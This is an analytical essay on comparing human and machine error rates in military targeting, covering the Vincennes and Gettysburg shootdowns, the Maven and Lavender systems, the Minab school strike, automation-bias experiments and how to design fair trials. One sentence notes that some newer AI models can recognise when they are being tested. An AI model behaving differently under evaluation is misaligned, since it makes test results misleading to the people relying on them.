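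His main source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built it. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier systems and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused. Operators therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched showed no altitude.

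Ding adds that the Navy's tests were too easy. Congressional auditors, who reported three weeks after the shootdown, found that crews in the tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the next attack.

Jaffe was recalling an argument he had lost almost fifty years earlier. By his own account, the managers had some good reasons. The screen had little room, operators might have received too much information, and the radar's vertical measurements were too imprecise to make the rate of climb easy to calculate. But Crowe, who was no critic of the crew, suggested much the same indicator in 1988 after visiting a mock-up of the system.

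Equipment design explains the F-14 label better than stress does. The supervisor's equipment showed him a real Mode II code from the wrong place, and a calm operator could have made the same mistake.

The mistaken reports of a descent are different, because the correct altitudes were easy to find. The crew's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000. One man read out rising altitudes while others in the room came to believe the aircraft was diving. An upward arrow on the large screen might have corrected them, but they had ignored the numbers and might have ignored the arrow too.

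Some of the evidence fits both readings. In the last two minutes, a sailor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles. Each request failed because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. Ding could reasonably blame the console. Crist pointed out that the officer was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training.

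Ding's cases show how poor design can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does. To find that out, he would also need to count the systems that contractors developed the same way but that caused no accidents.

### A procedure for mixed cases

Phrases such as "human error" hide most of this. An analyst who has to classify a mixed case can do better by asking three things:

- Would the machine have fired without the crew, on the settings in use that day?
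- Would the crew have fired if the machine's correct readings had been plainly in front of them?
- Who chose the settings and the rules?

The answers about the machine and the crew give four possibilities.

| | Crew would still have fired | Crew would have held fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone would have fired** | Error in the rules that both followed | Machine error that the crew did not catch |
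| **Machine alone would not have fired** | Error in the crew's judgment or orders | Error in passing information from machine to crew |

"Correct readings" here means what the sensors measured, such as altitude, speed and IFF code. It does not include the fact that the aircraft was an airliner. Nobody on the *Vincennes* wanted to shoot down an airliner, so a crew given that fact would always have held fire, and the question would be useless.

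With its settings that day, Aegis would almost certainly not have fired at Flight 655. It automatically labelled aircraft as enemies only if they flew faster than 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. But Ding points out that it could run at high levels of automation, including firing missiles. If someone had set it to attack every aircraft that came from Iran, ignored warnings and flew within ten miles, it would have killed the same 290 people. The answer therefore applies to one group of settings, and we can infer little from it about Aegis in general.

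The three senior officers disagreed about whether the crew would have fired with clear data. On Fogarty's view, the case probably belongs with errors in passing information, while on Crowe's it belongs with errors in the crew's judgment or orders, mainly orders. An analyst should record the dispute rather than choose an answer just to keep a table tidy. The Navy could have reduced the uncertainty by replaying the ship's data to other crews, some with the original displays and some with better ones.

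Headquarters and Rogers each bore some responsibility for the rules and settings. Headquarters had imposed the "assumed enemy" label, which Crist ordered corrected. Rogers had rearranged his crew's duties, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check on air threats. He had also taken his ship into the fight with the gunboats, and Cox reports that some other Navy officers thought he had created his own emergency.

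### The Red Sea, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

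The Navy published its findings a year later. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention faulty equipment.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' findings that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and that the Link 16 network had also been unreliable. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. Navy officials said the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

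The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. The *Vincennes* crew had ignored a computer that was right, whereas the *Gettysburg* crew trusted broken equipment, so telling crews to trust their machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented only one of these mistakes.

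The crew of the *Gettysburg* would very probably have held their fire if they had had a working IFF display. It is less clear what Aegis would have done alone. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the jets were tagged "unknown" when observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The published accounts do not establish whether a person or the software then changed "unknown" to "cruise missile". The case is either a machine error that the crew did not catch or an error in passing information.

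Commanders above the captain had shaped the conditions in which the crew worked. The *Gettysburg* led the group's air defence, yet it had sailed with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from worn equipment and limited practice.

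### Kuwait, March 2026

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait shows the risk of classifying a case too early. In its statement, CENTCOM reported that all six crew members were safe but did not specify whether a missile battery or another aircraft had fired.

On 5 March 2026, before the cause was confirmed, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated the incident as a warning about AI and said that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot. It gave less weight to a report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Further reports also blamed the fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the fighter may have been responding to Iranian drones, and notes that American officials had not confirmed this.

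Without an official account of the cause, none of the three questions can be answered, and the right entry is "undetermined". Even if a pilot fired, he may have acted on wrong information from his radar or IFF. An analyst would have attributed the three lost aircraft to a machine if he trusted the early commentary, or to a person if he trusted the later reports.

### The same cases under different rules

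The choice of rule can reverse a tally even when everyone agrees on the facts. The table classifies the two American cruisers under three rules an analyst might reasonably adopt.

| Count it as machine error if ... | *Vincennes* | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|
| the machine fired without a human decision | Human | Human |
| equipment malfunctioned and contributed | Human | Machine |
| better equipment or displays might have prevented the attack | Machine | Machine |

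The count is two human errors to none under the strictest rule, one each under the next, and two machine errors to none under the broadest. (Crowe would have disputed the last entry for the *Vincennes*.)

Patriot's friendly-fire rate also depends on which incidents are counted. Ding counts three in 12 engagements in 2003, or 25%, while Hawley's figure is 18%. Ding includes an F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot battery, which Hawley does not. In Ding's account, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet first.

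These choices also affect the human baseline. If a navy records the *Gettysburg* as a human error, crews look worse and an automated replacement looks better, even though an automated cruiser would have had the same broken IFF. Anyone who compares people with machines should publish the rule used to divide errors between them, apply it equally to both, and show how much reclassifying the disputed cases changes the result.

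## Measuring people and AI recommendations together

After a shootdown, an analyst can try to divide the error between crew and machine, but a force choosing a weapon has to know in advance how often the two together will make errors. This is because the usual alternative to an autonomous weapon is now a person who approves or rejects a machine's suggestions, rather than an unaided person.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons for them. Maven, a platform from Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine has several systems of its own.

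Armed forces that cut their targeting staff after adopting AI may find it hard to return to targeting without it, because they would no longer have enough people to do the job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an assessment in which an American corps using Maven with only twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

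There are three error rates to compare: the person's, the machine's, and that of the two together. The third cannot be calculated from the first two alone because it depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person notices.

### How much an approval adds

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows what different reviewers would do to that list (all the numbers are invented).

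| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Targets attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Approves nearly everything | 5 | 15 | 980 | 9.7% |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10.0% |
| Checks each target against fresh evidence | 70 | 90 | 840 | 3.6% |

The reviewer who approves nearly everything improves the machine's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Even if all 20 of this reviewer's rejections had been correct, 80 of the remaining 980 targets, or 8.2%, would still be wrong. A 98% approval rate therefore limits how much the reviewer can have improved accuracy, however carefully they considered each target. But a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the suggestions from a machine that was wrong only 1% of the time.

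Rejecting more targets does not help unless the reviewer can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Let *m* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the fraction of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the fraction of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The share of attacks that are wrong is then

*m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)].

If *c* equals *r*, this still equals *m*. The reviewer who rejects half the list at random leaves the share of attacks that are wrong unchanged and rejects 450 real targets, each of which may become a missed threat.

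Adding a machine can also increase a force's errors. If analysts working alone would have chosen wrong targets 6% of the time, giving them this machine raises the rate to 9.7% if they approve nearly everything it recommends. Something like this could have happened with early versions of Maven. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Analysts who accepted all of its answers would have dropped from 84% accuracy to 60%. The software has changed since then, so these figures are out of date, but evaluating any later version requires the same three numbers.

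### Experiments on trust in advice

People reviewing a machine's advice can fail by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting advice they have reason to think is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in a survey experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China.

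Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds. In each scored round, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

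Horowitz and Kahn found that people were especially likely to switch when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, which resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The study had few experts to compare them with, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

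In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed the 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's marks. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Every row of the table except the top one covers the easier rounds with AI advice.

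| | Public (702 people) | Cadets (236 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

By either denominator, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background, and beliefs about AI. After that adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's (95% confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). The cadets' advantage is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

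The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%). The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Practice scores did not significantly predict automation bias when the researchers included them in the analysis, although the public scored only 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, and people who are close to guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Knowledge of AI was not a significant predictor either, which weakens the idea that West Point's teaching about AI protects its cadets. Selection, general military training or the three years between the surveys might explain the gap. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, and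 many people's experience of AI changed a good deal.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that cadets distrust good advice as much as the public does. I doubt that the numbers support this. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, the public completed 3,510 easier rounds and the cadets 1,180. AI advice appeared in about 45% of the public's rounds and 44% of the cadets', or roughly 1,580 and 520 rounds. The researchers analysed 1,592 and 516, which is too many for them to have removed the rounds in which the AI agreed.

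If the count includes those rounds, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI, and kept the answer was recorded as averse to algorithms. The true rate of aversion would then be far lower than 44% and might differ between the two groups. The finding on automation bias is more reliable. Cadets were initially right more often, so wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

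The experiment is also limited as a guide to the combined error rate. Its advice was designed to be wrong about as often as it was right, so on a two-way question it carried no information and was best ignored. A real system that is right 90% of the time deserves more trust, but it also gives a reviewer less practice at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a machine may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors, so a force that upgrades the software has to measure the reviewer and machine together again.

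The test also could not measure what people overlook when a machine raises no alarm, because participants always answered before they saw any advice. It did not include fear, fatigue or any risk to life. The cadets were students who had a few seconds to judge a picture, whereas the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their system.

Aegis left the identification of Flight 655 to the *Vincennes* crew, who disregarded good data. That is a little different from overruling a machine's advice, so this textbook example of algorithm aversion needs care. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis identified the flight as an airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

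### Lavender in Gaza

No experiment has measured a targeting system's error rate in a war. The best-known figure from the field comes from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and concerns Lavender, Israeli software that searches large databases for people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine reported in April 2024 that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, and that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it early in the Gaza war. Keating (2026) repeats both claims in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*.

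The magazine's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then allowed wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters were men.

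The army rejected this description. It told journalists that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Vision of Humanity similarly says that analysts decided whether a recommendation qualified as a target and passed it to a more senior intelligence officer for confirmation. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the system's results to the confidence level Israeli commanders chose to accept.

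Israel's use of Lavender is well established, but the 10% error rate and the 20-second figure depend on the accounts of anonymous officers. They at least describe the sampling in specific terms, and an audit of this kind is a sensible way to estimate an error rate. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%, allowing for sampling error alone.

The larger uncertainty is what the auditors counted as correct. They checked the army's intelligence against more intelligence from the same army, so a mistake in the shared files could have gone unnoticed both times. They also checked affiliation, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Hamas governed Gaza and employed civilians, and some officers said that Lavender had marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters.

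The 10% error rate is also per person marked, not per civilian assessed. According to the magazine, the list held up to 37,000 names, which would mean up to about 3,700 errors. The rate holds for only one setting of the software. If commanders accept weaker evidence, the list gets longer and a larger share of it is likely to be wrong.

Completing the comparison would require the error rate of Israeli analysts choosing such targets unaided and the rate after they reviewed Lavender's list, but nobody has published either. If the officer's account of the review is accurate, the combined rate can't have been much below the machine's. For example, if a list of 1,000 names included 100 wrong ones, 10 of them women's, rejecting those 10 would leave 90 errors among 990 names, or 9.1%. If the army's account is accurate, the combined rate may have been much lower, but the army has released no figures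 to show this.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission later also concluded that the missiles were American.

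Satellite images also show that the building's use had changed. It had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, somebody fenced it off, removed watchtowers and opened public entrances, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

Sources differ on the number of dead. The final count from Minab's prosecutor was 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN mission counted 157. Press reports in March put the toll at 175 or more, and Iranian state media put it at 182 (168 children and 14 adults), according to Egypt Independent. A figure in the high 150s seems the most reliable, because the higher numbers mostly came earlier and the prosecutor's list breaks the deaths down by role.

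How the school became a target is less certain. Unnamed officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command made coordinates from that entry without checking it against newer evidence. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The note was in a system not connected to the one the targeters used, and they never saw it. As on the *Sides* and in Uruzgan, someone had information that could have stopped the attack.

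Accounts of Maven's role conflict. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven included the site in its first-day recommendations and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, former military leaders say that a fixed site like the base would have been chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

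Claude's role is also uncertain. The New York Times (2026) reported that the model does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, which is a narrower role than Kane and Chaudhry describe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played any part.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely to be the cause, which could be true if they meant that no software mistook a school for a barracks. Maven could still have copied the old label into a list that busy officers trusted more than they would have trusted the database. Just Security raises this possibility and points out that outdated information had misled American targeters long before Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly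 because of an old map.

On the evidence so far, Minab is a case where a person and a machine would have made the same mistake separately. A targeter working from the database would have chosen the school, and so would software reading the same entry. Relying on the same evidence raises the combined error rate. If a machine gets 10% of its targets wrong and a reviewer using separate evidence misses one in ten of those mistakes, about 1% of the attacks will be wrong. If the reviewer checks the same file instead, the figure stays at 10%, however careful the reviewer is.

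More time would not necessarily have helped either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people can work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. But the school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so someone needed to look at a recent picture, and the reported procedure did not require it. The Decoder's account suggests that a formal check of the target was optional and may not have taken place.

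One known mistake among the first day's thousand targets would mean an error rate of at least 0.1%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody has published an audit of the other 999. Larry Lewis, whose work on civilian casualties in Afghanistan found many misidentifications, told O'Connor that the main risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, a force can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

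The Pentagon has made this harder by withholding its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April 2026, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May, the command's head said the full inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, Crust News, a partisan site, relayed a Bloomberg report that officials planned to hold the document until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Bloomberg's sources said the document blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it. Until it does, the preliminary findings and the claims about Maven depend on unnamed sources.

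Palantir has meanwhile upgraded Maven, and Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the changes are meant to make the software review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This addresses the right fault, but checking the same database again would return the same label. The upgrade would have saved the school only if Maven also had access to the analyst's note or a recent image.

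### The Chinese ship

CNN reported in September 2026 that an AI-assisted mistake had nearly led to a confrontation with China. By Keating's account, the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI, and the report was "entirely false" about the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. One of CNN's unnamed sources thought the mistake had "almost started a war".

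Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI. The software might have invented the cargo and the analyst believed it. The analyst might equally have asked a leading question, misread a correct answer, or started from a false report that the software summarised. Only some of these errors would come from trusting a machine too much.

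Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Testing that claim requires comparing analysts' error rates with and without AI, and one alarming report isn't enough to do that. An intelligence agency would have to know how many reports its analysts write with AI and how many without it, and how many of each turn out to be false.

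The calculation should also include whoever caught the mistake. The analyst and the software failed together, but at least one other person in the organisation looked at the evidence, and the organisation did not board the ship. The case counts as an error if the measure is the analyst's conclusion, but as a correct though very late decision to hold back if the measure is what the organisation did. CNN did not report how the mistake was discovered, so it is unclear whether a routine check worked or someone was lucky.

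## Testing people and machines on the same task

None of these wartime cases provides error rates for people and machines that judged the same targets. A trial can provide them if its designers keep either side from gaining a hidden advantage. The hypothetical navy that wants a machine to decide whether to fire on small boats near an anchored ship could run such a trial.

### Choosing the task and the people

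The navy should first define the task precisely, such as deciding within 90 seconds whether to fire on a boat that comes within 1,000 metres of the ship. It then has to list the conditions, such as the harbours, the light, the weather and the number of boats in view at once. The list should include equipment failures, since faulty IFF contributed to the loss of the Tornado and to the *Gettysburg*'s mistake. The result will hold only for the listed conditions, so a test in a quiet harbour at noon does not give an error rate for a crowded strait at night.

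Next, the navy has to choose which people to test. This choice sets the human baseline, so it affects what it means for the machine to outperform people.

| Comparator | What a win for the machine would mean |
|---|---|
| Average crew, as now deployed | The machine makes fewer errors than today's crews |
| Best-trained crew, rested | The machine beats what the navy could achieve through training |
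| Crew at the end of a long watch | The machine is better when people are tired |
| Crew that receives the machine's recommendations | Handing over the decision works better than giving advice |

Researchers use very different human baselines when they compare AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of how AI compares with people in general, but not a study of naval gunnery, because the general public doesn't fire naval guns. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. That baseline is harder to match than a typical expert's attempt, and testing more experts on each task can raise it but not lower it.

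The navy should mainly compare the machine with the crews who would otherwise be on duty, as tired as they would normally be. It should also test a rested, well-trained crew, in case the machine does better only because the navy trains its people badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they were recruited. Developers who tested nobody have to explain why. The navy could publish the same facts about the crews it tests.

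### Equal information and time

The crew and the machine should judge the same boats from the same information, in the time that the real task allows. Equal conditions are hard to arrange. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force test of AI tools against human planners, in which 97% of one tool's plans were viable. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of a large briefing package, whereas the best tools retained all of it. But the company behind the 97% tool had first made sure that its software could process the package. The machine's memory is a real advantage, but preparing the data is outside help that a ship under attack may have nobody free to provide.

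Sensors raise a similar problem. If the machine has a thermal camera and the crew has only binoculars, the machine may do better only because the crew lacks a thermal camera. The navy can therefore run the trial twice, once with identical inputs to compare how well each side recognises boats, and once with the equipment each side would have at sea to see which arrangement makes fewer errors.

Some differences will remain, because no ethical trial can make a crew believe that it is about to die. People who know that the boats are harmless may fire more freely than they would at sea, or hold back because someone is scoring them. Simple software responds the same way whether or not the danger is real, but some newer AI models can recognise a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, includes controls for "evaluation-awareness". The navy should at least report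 the differences that it can't remove, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

### Decoys, surrenders and separate scores

If every boat in the trial is either an obvious attacker or an obvious ferry, the people and the machine will both do well and the navy will learn little. The trial also needs attackers disguised as fishermen, and fishermen who behave suspiciously, perhaps by speeding towards the ship with a jammed throttle. It should include attackers who raise their hands in surrender and wounded attackers drifting past. The law protects them, so a machine that correctly recognises an enemy boat would still be wrong to fire. The navy should stage these cases itself, because if it takes them from old incident reports, it may mark correct answers as errors when a report was wrong.

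The navy should score wrongful engagements and missed threats separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a machine makes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 boats are hostile. One machine attacks no harmless boats but misses 20 hostile ones. Another stops every hostile boat but attacks 20 harmless ones. Both are 98% accurate, yet the first lets through 40% of the attackers and the second may kill 20 fishing crews.

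*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people searched images for armed individuals with and without help from a detection program. The study separated targets the searcher never looked at from targets the searcher looked at but mistook for friends. The program did not reduce the second kind of miss among the more perceptive searchers. Among the less perceptive, a hint of a reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). A navy that recorded where its crews looked could tell whether they needed help finding boats or judging them.

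Most recognition software also has an adjustable threshold, the confidence level at which it labels something a target. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful engagements but increases missed threats. A supplier who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make the machine look better than it will be at sea. The navy should set the threshold before the test, ideally at a level where the machine misses about as many threats as the crew does, and then compare the wrongful engagements of the two.

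The navy should decide the rest of the analysis beforehand for the same reason. *Evaluation Cards* recommends an analysis and reporting plan, readiness checks that outsiders can verify, and a pilot run to calibrate the baselines. The navy's plan should state the main measure, the number of trials, and the rules for discarding a trial when equipment breaks. Without a plan, an analyst can search many conditions for a favourable result. If the crew and machine are equally good and an analyst compares them separately in 20 independent conditions, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 64% (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

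### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the crew and the machine each judge 1,000 harmless boats, and the crew wrongly attacks 8 while the machine wrongly attacks 3. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would split 11 errors at least this unevenly about 23% of the time, so the trial doesn't establish that the machine is better. The navy would need to test each on about 3,400 harmless boats to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

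Testing the crew and the machine on the same boats can help, because an analyst can then ignore the boats that both got wrong. If the crew had also wrongly attacked the 3 boats that the machine did, the crew would have 5 errors left and the machine none. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. The two Patriot shootdowns in 41,000 sorties imply a rate of 1 in 20,500, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700. At the lower rate, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more shootdowns, and at the higher rate, only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. The higher rate is about 30 times the lower.

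If a machine makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. A machine that errs with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of making no errors, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

| Record | Estimated rate | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% |
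| 2 errors in 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 0 errors in 41,000 sorties | 0 | Up to 1 in 13,700 |
| 0 errors in 61,500 sorties | 0 | Up to 1 in 20,500 |

If a new air defence system made no errors in 41,000 sorties, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 13,700, which is worse than Patriot's rate of 1 in 20,500 (two errors in 41,000 sorties). To rule out a rate higher than Patriot's, the new system would need about 61,500 sorties without an error, or about 97,000 if it made one error.

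Even a system with half Patriot's estimated error rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 61,500 sorties without an error (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22). The 61,500 figure also assumes that Patriot's true rate was exactly 1 in 20,500. If the true rate was at the low end of its interval, the new system would need about 507,000 error-free sorties. A force that requires proof of superiority will therefore reject many better machines, but if it accepts a short error-free record instead, it will approve some worse ones.

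### Why repeated trials may add little

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that once we know the error rate, the result of one trial doesn't help us predict the next. Trials of a single software version usually violate this assumption because every copy has the same weaknesses, such as Patriot's difficulty identifying descending jets with a broken IFF. If the software correctly identifies an ordinary airliner, testing it on another hundred nearly identical airliners adds almost no information.

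Suppose a supplier reports 60,000 clean simulated sorties, made up of 600 different situations run 100 times each. If the software always responds the same way to a given situation, the supplier has effectively run 600 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 200, not 1 in 20,000. Small variations between runs may make the repeats somewhat more informative. Statisticians adjust for the repetition by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per situation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 60,000 runs are equivalent to about 5,500 independent trials.

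Human trials have a milder form of the problem because crews differ. A hundred decisions by one crew provide little evidence about the rest of the navy, so the trial needs many crews.

An update may remove a blind spot or create a new one, so a clean record for the old version may not apply to the new one. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) ask whether testers considered that new data might overwrite the software and require repeat tests. Their question is one of 565 in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a checklist about the risks of autonomous systems. Retraining on the same data can also change a system, because different runs can produce different models.

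### What driving has that war lacks

Self-driving cars are the best-developed case of a machine with a measured human baseline. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles, and people drove about 222 billion in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways at the time, so the study excluded motorway crashes and mileage from the human figures.

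Matching the crashes was harder because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while over half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. The researchers read each company report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 incidents, and 64 of those 159 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372 reported incidents involving driverless Waymo cars would have raised the rate to about 7.4 and made the cars look worse than human drivers.

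They then compared the two groups by type of crash.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate relative to people's (people = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
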